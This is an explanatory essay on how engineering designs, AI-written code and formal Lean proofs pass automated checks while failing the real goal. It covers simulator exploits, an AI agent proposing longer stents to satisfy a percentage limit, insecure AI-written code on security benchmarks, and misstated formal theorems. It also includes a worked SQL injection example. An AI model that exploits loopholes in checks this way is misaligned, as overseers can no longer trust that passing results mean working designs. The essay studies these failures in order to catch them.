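*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks from nine fields, including robotics, structures and analog chips. An answer key would not work because many designs can solve such a task. For example, countless controllers could regulate the temperature of a stirred tank. To grade a response, a program extracts the model's design, simulates it and measures properties such as how quickly the system settles and how far it overshoots.

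The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time, and no model passed any of the analog chip tasks. Guo and colleagues also let models revise their designs on 71 of the tasks after seeing their scores and simulation logs. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%, though the analog chip designs still failed. The feedback and the final grade came from the same simulation, so the higher rate does not show how the revised designs would do in a different one. These models are now old, but the kinds of mistake they made are informative. The team labelled errors by hand for three models, and at most 9% were calculation errors. Missing engineering knowledge and violated constraints were far more common.

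Singh and colleagues had eight models from 2025 and early 2026 each write programs to draw 300 mechanical parts, then tested the designs in stages. Of the 2,400 attempts, only 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 432 of those met the stated dimensions and manufacturing rules. The team also compared the simulated stress and movement of the models' parts with those of reference parts. About a third matched where a comparison was possible.

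Testing a part at only one size could miss a fault. In one flange, a setting meant to change only the outer radius also changed the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference part.

The simulations in CADEngBench also have limits. The original drawings did not record what loads the parts would bear, so the benchmark assigns its own. It also leaves out *buckling*, in which a slender part under compression suddenly bows sideways. Consider a steel strip 500 mm long, 20 mm wide and 3 mm thick, free to pivot at both ends, that has to carry 1,400 N. The stress is 1,400 / (20 × 3), or about 23 MPa, less than a tenth of what the steel can take. The load at which the strip buckles is

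π² × stiffness × (width × thickness³ / 12) / length²

With steel's stiffness of 200,000 MPa, this comes to about 355 N, a quarter of the required load. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) warns of this kind of failure in designs that score well on shape, and includes buckling in its analysis.

### A judge without the simulation

*Vibe Building* (2026) measured the effect of replacing the calculation with a model judge. A language model designed buildings and revised them after each verdict. The judge received the brief, the building code limits and the design's dimensions, but no simulation results.

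| Source of the verdict | Designs declared to pass | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 49.4% | 20.6% |
| Calculated margins | 77.8% | 77.8% |

About 58% of the designs the judge accepted were failures, and the share was still 57% with a stronger judge. The test cases were harder than average, which probably raised both figures. Wrong verdicts also harmed the designs, because misdirected repairs used up 44% of the evaluations.

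Calculations did not catch every failure either. On another set of tasks, 43% to 72% of feasible designs were unbuildable, depending on the system. Some designs with thick columns had passed only by violating a clause that the check did not enforce. Ruling them out cut the raw pass rate from 91% to 62%, but raised the share that passed full verification from 36% to 45% and reduced concrete use by about 10%. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) similarly counts a failure when an agent commits to a design whose physical, fabrication and control requirements cannot all be met.

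### Designs fitted to the simulator

*Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) had language models build machines from blocks in a simulation. Some machines that looked sensible failed, while some odd-looking ones scored well by exploiting the simulated physics. A grader who judged only by appearance would get both kinds wrong, and one who judged only by score might approve a machine that could not work outside the simulation.

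*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such exploits from researchers who use *evolutionary algorithms*, programs that repeatedly copy the best designs with small random changes. In 1997, one such program searched for software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to it. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

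Another exploit came from a soft-robot simulator that saved computing time by updating the positions of robots with few cells less often. A foot moving down at 1 metre per second travels 1 mm between updates a thousandth of a second apart, but 5 cm if they are a twentieth of a second apart. With the longer gap, the foot could sink into the floor before the simulator registered a collision, and the force that corrected the error then threw it upwards. The robots evolved into tiny bodies that vibrated across the floor on this free energy. The researchers stopped this by raising the minimum size, changing how the simulator set the time between updates and adding damping at the ground.

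Fixing a simulator can take more than one attempt. In one collaboration, physicists searching for new low-energy arrangements of carbon got one with every atom at the same point. They corrected their energy model, but the search then found a different violation of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

A design can also fail without a bug. One evolutionary search produced a system of lenses that outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two. The system met the formal specification, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to limit the thickness.

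### A circuit fitted to its chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested every design on a real chip instead of in a simulator. Software could rewire the chip's cells, and the experiment used a 10-by-10 block of them in one corner. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. It had no clock, and each cell reacted in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones alone.

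The search kept 50 circuits at a time. Each received ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order, and its score was the difference between its average output for the two tones. Thompson had to adjust this scoring because the search otherwise got stuck on useless circuits that copied their input to their output. These circuits earned a small score because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones.

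After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors. Only 32 of the 100 cells affected the result. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet holding these unconnected cells at a fixed value made the circuit worse. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

The score did not require the circuit to work under conditions other than those of the search. The circuit ran correctly across the temperatures it was exposed to during the search, a 10 °C range centred on about 31 °C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. The circuit's score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, and it also did worse on another chip of the same type.

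Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, repeated this kind of experiment on modern chips and measured how designs transferred. A simple hand-made oscillator ran at 9.4 to 9.9 MHz on four chips of the same model, a spread of about 6%. An evolved oscillator gave no output on two of three other chips and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Even on its original chip, it only partly did what the team wanted, because the score counted voltage pulses over one second and the winning circuit reached the target count with irregular pulses. In later measurements, it missed the target by up to 100 pulses per second.

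### A stent in two simulations

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a current model, to improve a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag struts that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Doctors crimp (squeeze) the stent onto a balloon and then inflate the balloon inside the vessel. The metal stretches most at the bends in the struts, and magnesium alloys crack fairly easily, so the agent had to reduce the strain there. It could change about 1,650 dimensions, and each simulation took about two hours.

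The team left out crimping to keep the simulations that short. It then checked one of the agent's designs in a fuller simulation that other researchers had built for the same stent. The agent never saw this simulation.

| Change from the original stent | Simulation used for the design | Fuller simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Strain in the most strained bends | 25% lower | 14% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot | Not simulated | 63% lower |
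| Share of metal past the damage threshold | Not simulated | 8.6%, up from 7.0% |
| Force needed for crimping | Not simulated | About 16% higher |

The design was still better where it mattered most, but its advantage in strain shrank by almost half. Two of the quantities that got worse were ones the agent could not see. The simulations also used different magnesium alloys, so crimping alone may not explain the smaller advantage. A later design cut the strain by 32% in the shorter simulation, but the team did not run it through the fuller one. Both designs exist only in simulation, so measurements on a real stent could differ again.

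Starostina and colleagues ran a conventional optimisation program, Tosca, on the same stent. Its target was the highest stress on the surfaces it could move, which it cut by 39% over 15 simulations. Strain in the bends improved by at most 10% and then partly worsened. Strain also built up in areas outside Tosca's target, and one spot reached 2.7 times the highest strain for which the simulation had data. Beyond that point the simulated stress stays constant, so a target based on stress does not reflect further increases in strain. The team notes that an expert with a different set-up might well get good results from Tosca.

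The team also closed some loopholes before the agent started. A stent shortens as it expands, and a longer stent could meet a percentage limit on this shortening without shortening any less. A 39 mm stent that shortens by 1.33 mm loses 3.4% of its length, but a 41 mm stent that shortens by the same amount loses only 3.2%. In trial runs, the model did propose longer stents, so the team set the limit in millimetres. It also counted any design that crashed the simulation as a failure.

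### What would have caught each failure

Engineers guard against these failures by testing under varied conditions, requiring a *safety margin* (strength beyond what the expected load needs), repeating the analysis in an independent simulator, and running physical tests that go from small to full scale. The table gives estimates of how well each defence would have worked in five of the cases.

| Failure | Varied conditions | Safety margin | Independent simulator | Physical test |
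|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket bends sideways | Yes, with a sideways load | Perhaps | No, if given the same load | Only with a sideways push |
| Aircraft brake uses enormous force | Unlikely | No | Very likely | Yes |
| Lens is 20 metres thick | No | No | No | Yes, as soon as someone tries to make it |
| Circuit depends on its chip | Yes, with other chips | Only for small changes | Yes, but it might reject any such circuit | Only on other chips |
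| Stent is harder to crimp | Yes, with crimping | No | Yes, if it includes crimping | Yes |

A safety margin protects against loads somewhat worse than expected. The bracket on edge can take 2.2 times its downward load. If the rules had required a factor of 3, the engineer might have chosen a bar 47 mm deep, and the stress with the sideways push would have been about 235 MPa, just low enough for the bracket to survive. But a margin helps only if it applies to the right quantity. The thin strip has a tenfold margin against crushing and still buckles, and any design meets the required margin against a force recorded as zero.

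Optimisation also tends to use up the margin the limits allow. The agent's best stent was only 0.003 mm inside its inner-diameter limit, and the simulation ignored manufacturing tolerances. Engineers therefore have to build any margin they want to keep into the limit from the start.

Testing under varied conditions would have helped Thompson's circuit most, and Thompson proposed doing so. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. But this kind of testing covers only the conditions someone thinks to vary. The carrier brake's simulated aircraft already included heavy bombers, and still nobody noticed the overflow at first.

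An independent simulator is most useful for catching bugs, because a second team is unlikely to make the same programming error. It is much less useful for catching omissions if both teams start from the same list of loads. It can also be slow. The fuller stent simulation took 17 hours for the original stent and 39 for the agent's design, so engineers can run it on a few finished designs, but it is hardly practical at every step of a search.

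Expert review, the easiest check, would have caught the lens immediately. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in geology, where an evolutionary search inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. Its answers scored very well on a standard measure, but an expert saw chaotic piles of rock that nobody with experience of such data would accept. Experts cannot see an overflow in a drawing, but they often know limits that are missing from the specification.

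Physical tests can start small. A brake for carrier landings could first stop a weight on a test rig, where excessive force would snap a cable instead of injuring a pilot. Simulation can also narrow down what to test. In another project that Lehman and colleagues describe, a program used simulation to collect many ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When the real robot was damaged, it took less than two minutes to try some of them and find one that worked. Such trials are practical for a robot that can fall over safely, but each trial of a new stent puts a patient at risk.

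## Working code that fails under attack or in production

Software tests mostly try inputs that a well-meaning user would enter, one at a time, on a lightly loaded machine. A program can pass them all and still show private data to a stranger, or break when thousands of people use it at once. Security engineers call a fault that an attacker can exploit a *vulnerability*.

### A search that returns everyone's notes

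The function below looks up a user's notes by title. It builds an SQL database query by joining pieces of text.

```python
def find_notes(db, user, title):
    query = ("SELECT text FROM notes WHERE owner = '" + user
             + "' AND title = '" + title + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Suppose Alice has two notes, titled "shopping" and "Bob's birthday".

| Title that Alice searches for | Original function | Repaired function |
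|---|---|---|
| `shopping` | Her shopping note | Her shopping note |
| `holiday` | Nothing | Nothing |
| `Bob's birthday` | Database error | Her birthday note |
| `' OR '1'='1` | Every user's notes | Nothing |

The quotation mark at the start of the last title ends the text early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command:

```sql
SELECT text FROM notes WHERE owner = 'alice' AND title = '' OR '1'='1'
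```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, and '1'='1' is always true, so every row in the table matches. This attack is an *SQL injection*. The repair sends the query and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command:

```python
def find_notes(db, user, title):
    query = "SELECT text FROM notes WHERE owner = ? AND title = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (user, title)).fetchall()
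```

Both versions pass any test that uses only titles like the first two, so training a model on such tests would not favour the safe one.

### Load, timing and rare states

Some faults appear only when two requests arrive at nearly the same moment, so a developer who tests the program alone will never see them. For example, a program might sell the last ticket to a concert by reading how many are left, checking that the number is above zero, and saving the new number 5 milliseconds later. If another buyer's request arrives within those 5 milliseconds, both buyers get the same ticket. When requests arrive at random, about one a minute, the chance of this is roughly 1 in 12,000. At 200 requests a second, it is 63%.

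Other faults don't change the program's answer. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to write the password check for the web framework Django. Some accounts have no usable password, and the agent's code rejected those logins immediately. The rejection was correct, but it came measurably faster than the response to a username that didn't exist. An attacker who timed the responses could therefore identify real usernames and target their owners. Django's own code avoids this by running a fake password check that takes about as long as a real one.

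A fault can also depend on an unusual state. The compiler for Vyper, a programming language for blockchains, once mishandled arrays rebuilt from their own contents. It saved the array's new length before copying the data, so later checks used the wrong length and let a program read and write outside the array. The fix swaps two lines. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that every functional test in the project still passes with the lines in their original order.

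### How often working code is insecure

Zhao and colleagues built the SusVibes benchmark from 186 features of open-source Python projects. Human developers had written each feature insecurely and later fixed it. The team removed the feature, and an agent had to write it again from a description that didn't mention the flaw. One set of tests checked whether the new code worked, and another, based mainly on the tests that accompanied the original fix, checked whether it had the old flaw. The team kept a task only if the old insecure code passed the first set and failed the second, and the fixed code passed both.

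Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks and adds newer models. Endor Labs sells security tools for AI-written code, so it benefits commercially from bad results, but the method comes from academic researchers. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench; Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark, turns 150 vulnerabilities into 450 tasks across seven languages. In each task, an agent writes a function, whole files or a large part of a project, and hidden security tests carry out real attacks on the running program.

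| Benchmark | Model | Code works | Works and passes security tests | Share of working code that fails security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Endor Labs, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |
| Endor Labs, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| LSCBench, October 2026 | Six models | 73.6% to 91.3% | 16.4% to 25.1% | At least 66% for each |

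These percentages don't apply to code in general, because the researchers chose tasks on which people had already made a security mistake. Wu and colleagues also favoured the hardest of the available public vulnerabilities. On the other hand, each task's tests check only for particular flaws, so code that passes may contain others.

Figures are lower for less selective tasks. *BaxBench* (2025) has models write 28 kinds of web application from scratch, in several languages, and attacks them with exploits written by experts. The exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three newer runs of the 28 applications. Exploits succeeded against 22 of the 73 working programs (30%), though some security tests did not finish, so the true share may be higher. When the prompt spelled out the precautions the exploits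 test for, the share fell to 9 of 67 (13%).

Few users could write such a prompt, since they would have to know the risks in advance. Naming just the category of weakness to avoid helps less. When Zhao and colleagues did this with Claude 4 Sonnet, the share of tasks with secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share with working solutions fell slightly. When the agent had to pick the relevant categories itself, it listed about seven per task and still often missed the right one.

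The scoring of security tests can be wrong too. Endor Labs originally compared the number of failed tests with the number it expected to fail. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a patch to Pillow, an image library, that counted as secure because it failed two tests when the limit was three, even though one of the two was the security test itself. Memorised fixes also inflated scores. When Endor Labs discounted them, Claude Opus 5's share of secure solutions fell from 46.4% to 32.4% (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*).

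The best-known industry figure comes from Veracode, which sells security testing. In its 2026 report, more than 100 models produced secure code 56% of the time on average, up from 55% about a year earlier, although nearly all of their code compiled (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*). An average over so many models can hide progress by the best ones. On Endor Labs' benchmark, the share of working code that was secure rose from 29.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.5% with GPT-6 Astra.

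### What developers notice

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava, Kumar and Boneh, 2023) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant is long obsolete, so the experiment is weak evidence about the security of code written with today's assistants. But seeing a program work still doesn't show a user whether it has a hidden vulnerability.

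A study from November 2026 shows which faults developers do notice. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, combined three sources:

- *Fixes in public projects*: 914 changes had descriptions such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". After removing duplicates, inaccessible pages and false matches, the team had 230.
- *Conversations with ChatGPT*: in 299 shared conversations, the model had apologised or conceded a mistake. The team found 453 exchanges about a real fault in the code.
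- *Interviews*: 20 people who regularly use AI coding tools described the problems they had met.

The result is a list of 87 types of fault in eight main categories. Incorrect behaviour is the largest category, with 38.8% of cases, and code that fails to build accounts for about a quarter. None of the eight categories is security, although the benchmark results show that AI-written code can be insecure. This is probably because the method finds only faults that somebody noticed and wrote about, and a vulnerability causes no trouble until someone attacks it. Faults involving simultaneous requests, like the double ticket sale, are also rare, with seven cases.

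Comparing the sources supports this explanation. Fundamentally wrong algorithms appeared 54 times in conversations but only 7 times in fixes to public projects, probably because developers saw that the code didn't work and never added it. Failures on unusual inputs got through more often, with 25 cases in conversations and 13 in fixes. In one project, Copilot updated a security library to a new version and made up the checksum, the value used to confirm that a download is genuine. The script would have fetched the right file and then rejected it. Nineteen of the 20 interviewees mentioned subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading.

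### Outages

Evidence that AI-written code causes failures in production is weaker. Tufano and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that internal Amazon documents linked a series of serious outages partly to changes made with AI. A partial link doesn't show how many of the outages would have happened anyway.

A more widely quoted figure is that 81% of engineering leaders had an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools within six months. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces it to Undo, a debugging software company that surveyed 300 leaders at large American and British companies. The leaders judged for themselves whether AI was involved, and the figure has no comparison with human-written code.

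Without that comparison, 81% doesn't show that AI-written code is riskier. Suppose half of a company's code comes from AI and is exactly as reliable as the rest. If the company has three unrelated incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves AI-written code is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A more useful survey would count incidents per thousand changes for each kind of code.

### Looking for hidden flaws

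A code reviewer can catch any kind of flaw, including one that no tool has a rule for, but review is expensive. Claude Fable 5.1's run on Endor Labs' benchmark cost $672 and produced 156 working patches, of which 67 were secure. Haynes estimates that reviewing all 156 would cost about $7,800, assuming half an hour per patch at $100 an hour. The reviewer would have to read every patch because the test results don't distinguish the secure ones from the insecure ones.

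Models can do some of this reading. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on filling in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The share of secure solutions averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure than when it was secure. But when asked to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, so a separate review can catch many flaws that the same model has just written. If a reviewer caught 70% of the flawed patches in Fable 5.1's run and rejected no secure ones, the flawed share of accepted patches would fall from 57% to about 29%.

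That estimate is optimistic, because Sun and colleagues gave the agents only insecure code to review, so the 69.9% comes without a false-alarm rate. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* counts both kinds of error when models search a project for vulnerabilities. People had confirmed 231 flaws in the code. If P is the share of a model's reports that are real and R is the share of real flaws it finds, its score is

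100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives more weight to R because a missed flaw stays in the code. A model that finds 80% of the flaws and is right in 40% of its reports scores 67, while one that finds 40% and is right in 80% of its reports scores 44. But the first model would raise about 277 false alarms and the second about 23. At half an hour each, dismissing the first model's false alarms would take about 139 hours, so a small team might reasonably prefer the second.

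In *static analysis*, a program examines code without running it. A simple rule could flag every database query that joins pieces of text, which would catch `find_notes` in a fraction of a second. It would also flag harmless queries whose pieces are all fixed, and miss injections written in a form it doesn't cover. The number of false alarms therefore depends on the tool's rules and on the project. Checks that match text can also pass insecure code. Wu and colleagues found that some existing security tests searched the source code for certain words, which could appear in a comment. They rewrote the tests and confirmed that insecure code still failed with the real fix pasted in as comments.

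*Fuzzing* runs the program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes and other errors. Suppose a fuzzer sends `find_notes` random eight-character titles made from the 95 printable keyboard characters. About 8% of them contain exactly one apostrophe, which causes a database error, so 50 titles would reveal the problem with about 98% probability. Each error comes with an input that reproduces it, so false alarms about crashes are rare. But a basic fuzzer would miss a title that returned everyone's notes without an error. It would also have little chance of finding a fault triggered by only one eight-character title, since there are more than six quadrillion possible titles. Practical fuzzers improve the odds by modifying inputs that reached new parts of the program.

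Attacks by people or models can find faults that never cause an error. Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices, once let anyone on the network read its error log without logging in. Compagna reports that the log could contain sensitive data. The page worked as intended for its owner, so neither functional tests nor a crash would have revealed the problem. An attacker could find it simply by requesting the page without a password. A successful attack of this kind is unlikely to be a false alarm, because the tester has obtained the private data.

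## Formally checked proofs and programs that state the wrong thing

Unlike a security test, which covers only the attacks somebody tries, a formal proof can cover every input. But it proves only the formal statement, which may differ from what people wanted.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people also write mathematics, usually with the help of Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. Here are two very short theorems:

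```lean
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl

theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

In each one, the *formal statement* comes before `:=` and the *proof term* comes after it. Lean's *kernel*, a small program that users have to trust, checks whether the term proves the statement. In the first theorem, the term `rfl` proves an equation if both sides compute to the same value. The kernel computes both sides, finds that they match, and accepts the proof. It would reject `rfl` as a proof that 2 + 2 = 5.

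The second statement means "if A and B are true, then B and A are true". Its proof term is a function that takes a proof `h` of "A and B" and returns the two halves in the opposite order. The kernel checks that `h.2` proves B and `h.1` proves A. Long proofs work the same way, although people and models usually write commands that build the term for them. The kernel checks the finished term, so it doesn't matter whether a careful expert or an unreliable model produced it.

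A proof can still contain a gap, because Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or add *axioms*, statements the kernel accepts without proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 formal statements. The project counts a proof only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A model could also change a definition so that the same words mean something different, so the project also uses tools such as Comparator, which checks that a proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate, trusted file.

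Unless the proof checker's kernel has a bug, a proof it accepts establishes that the statement follows from the axioms and definitions. People still have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a developer wants a verified function that sorts numbers and writes this specification:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
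  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def cheat (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem cheat_sorts : Sorts cheat :=
  fun xs => List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Sorts` requires that, for every list `xs`, no number in the output is larger than a later one. The function `cheat` always returns an empty list, which contains no numbers in the wrong order, so the proof that it meets the specification is valid even though the function is useless.

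Also requiring the output to have the same elements as the input fixes the specification, but only if that requirement is worded carefully. The table shows which outputs three specifications would accept for the list 3, 1, 3.

| Output | Sorted | Sorted, with the same set of values | Sorted, with each value the same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accepts (wrong) | Rejects | Rejects |
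| 1, 3 | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (wrong) | Rejects |
| 1, 3, 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3, 1, 3 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

In Lean, adding `∧ (f xs).Perm xs` to the end of `Sorts` gives the last version. That version still doesn't limit running time, so a function that took a year to sort a long list would pass.

### Easier problems than the one intended

In November 2025, Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs, proved Erdős problem 124 overnight. Paul Erdős had listed the problem as open in two 1997 collections. Alexeev, who started the run, explains in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that in 1996 Erdős and three colleagues had posed a different version that still appears to be open. Erdős later reworded it and changed its conditions, perhaps without noticing that this gave it a simple solution. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a 2025 discussion started by Nguyễn,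 Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, confirmed that the proof was correct but compared the problem's difficulty to that of a competition question.

Other errors arise in the translation into Lean. The formal version of problem 480 required m to be nonzero instead of n, and Aristotle found a counterexample that exploited this mistake. The counterexample also relied on a *junk value*, a value that Lean's library assigns to an expression that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. For instance, the library sets 1/0 to 0. The statement of problem 56 lacked a condition that mathematicians had taken for granted, so Aristotle could find a counterexample with values as small as 2, whereas a known counterexample used a parameter of 212.

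Problem 728 became trivial because the original source left out a condition. The task is, roughly, to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Both a and b must be greater than εn, and a + b must be greater than n + C log n, where ε and C are positive constants. If ε is 0.1 and C is 5, then n = 10, b = 10 and a = 12 is a solution, because 12! × 10! divides 10! × 12!, and 22 is greater than 10 + 5 log 10, or about 21.5. Setting b equal to n works for any C, as long as ε is below 1 and a is large enough. The corrected statement also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for another constant C′. For large n, b can then no longer equal n, because a would have to be greater than εn but less than C′ log n.

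By October 2026, contributors to *Formal Conjectures* had fixed 291 statements that did not match the intended problem.

| Source of the error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translating part of the text wrongly | 140 | Leaving out a condition that the text includes |
| Overlooking how Lean represents something | 103 | Requiring every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, although Lean gives each polynomial infinitely many zero coefficients |
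| Missing an unstated convention | 23 | Asking about all N when the source meant large N |
| Copying a misquoted problem | 15 | Requiring a quantity to equal a value when the original allowed smaller ones |
| Misreading Lean's grammar | 9 | Putting a bracket in the wrong place |
| Following a mathematical mistake in the source | 1 | Problem 728 |

In the polynomial example, no polynomial meets the definition. A claim about all such polynomials would therefore be *vacuously* true, meaning that it holds only because there are none.

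Most mismatches don't make a problem easier. In an audit of 100 statements from the collection, 14 did not match their sources. Seven of these were still at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove and only three were weaker. But a prover will solve the weakened problems first. Suppose 30 of 1,000 open problems have trivial formal versions, and a system proves 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will produce about 37 accepted proofs, 27 of them for the wrong problem. Similarly, when the project's team inspected the output of AlphaProof and similar provers, it mainly found faulty statements.

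The risk is greater when a model writes the statement itself. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), a self-published evaluation, tested Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements had the right meaning, so nearly a third of the accepted proofs were for a different theorem. If developers rewarded a model for every accepted proof and let it choose the statement, training would favour statements that are easy to prove.

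Some systems already write both the formal statement and its proof. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) describes how AxiomProver received a conjecture in ordinary mathematical language and the instruction to "State and prove" it in Lean. It returned one file with the formal statement and another with the proof. Lean's kernel can check the proof, but a mathematician has to read the statement to confirm that it matches the original conjecture.

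### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles the problem.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
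|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every flow that starts smooth stays smooth |
| B | Repeating | None | Every flow that starts smooth stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Any smooth force that meets certain limits | Some flow that starts smooth breaks down |
| D | Repeating | Any smooth force that meets certain limits | Some flow that starts smooth breaks down |

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved statements C and D of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it as a vortex shrinks and speeds up without limit. This solves the problem as the institute wrote it but does not settle statements A or B, which concern fluids with no outside force.

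In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that a flow can also break down without a force, one of the results that Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that many mathematicians regard the unforced case as the real version of the problem. An unforced breakdown is the stronger result because zero counts as a smooth force. In infinite space, it would prove C and disprove A, but a breakdown that needs a force proves only C. A headline could describe either result as showing the equations "blow up", so a reader has to check the condition on the force to tell them apart.

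OpenAI used the formal statement already in *Formal Conjectures* rather than writing its own, and changed only technical details such as notation. Other people had prepared the statement independently of the proof, which makes it much less likely that an error in the statement happened to suit the proof. The collection served the same purpose for two other results in 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem.

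### What proof prevents in software

Engineers have also verified large programs. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 20 person-years for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. Two older studies show what such verification can achieve and where faults remain.

The first concerns compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a formally verified core, they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. One came from a description of the PowerPC processor that left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. In about six processor-years of testing,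 they found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code, although they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) reports 16 bugs from a study of three verified systems that coordinate data across several computers, none of them in the verified protocols. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the protocols to the network and the disk, and the others were in specifications and verification tools. For example, a server running Verdi, one of the three systems, could lose data if it crashed while updating a saved snapshot. The proof assumed that saving and restoring data would work.

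### When models write the specification, code and proof

Models could make verification much cheaper. *CLEVER* tests this on 161 short programming tasks, each of which has four steps:

1. The model reads an English description and writes a specification in Lean.
2. It proves that this specification is equivalent to a reference that a person wrote and the model did not see in step 1.
3. It writes the program.
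4. It proves that the program meets the reference specification.

The best systems in 2025 completed 1 of the 161 tasks in *CLEVER*. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, reran the benchmark with newer models, better tools and more time, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59. They also found faulty reference specifications in 80 tasks, and *CLEVER*'s creators accepted all of these findings. Annotators had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each reference and another 15 reviewing it, so careful people can easily get a specification wrong.

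The models did far better on sound tasks. GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct for 72 of the 78 tasks with sound references. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an acceptable specification of its own, and a program it proved met that specification, for 151 of the 157 tasks that were possible to complete. Models first judged which specifications were acceptable, and the researchers inspected Claude's.

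The faulty references often went unnoticed when a model only had to prove a program correct. Of the 104 programs that Claude proved correct against *CLEVER*'s references, 34 were for tasks with a faulty reference or supporting definition. Some of those programs may do what the English description asked, but their proofs don't establish that they do.

A formal check can also reject a program that works. One task is to find the nth prime Fibonacci number. The obvious program searches until it finds that number, but nobody has proved that there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers, so nobody can prove that the search always ends.

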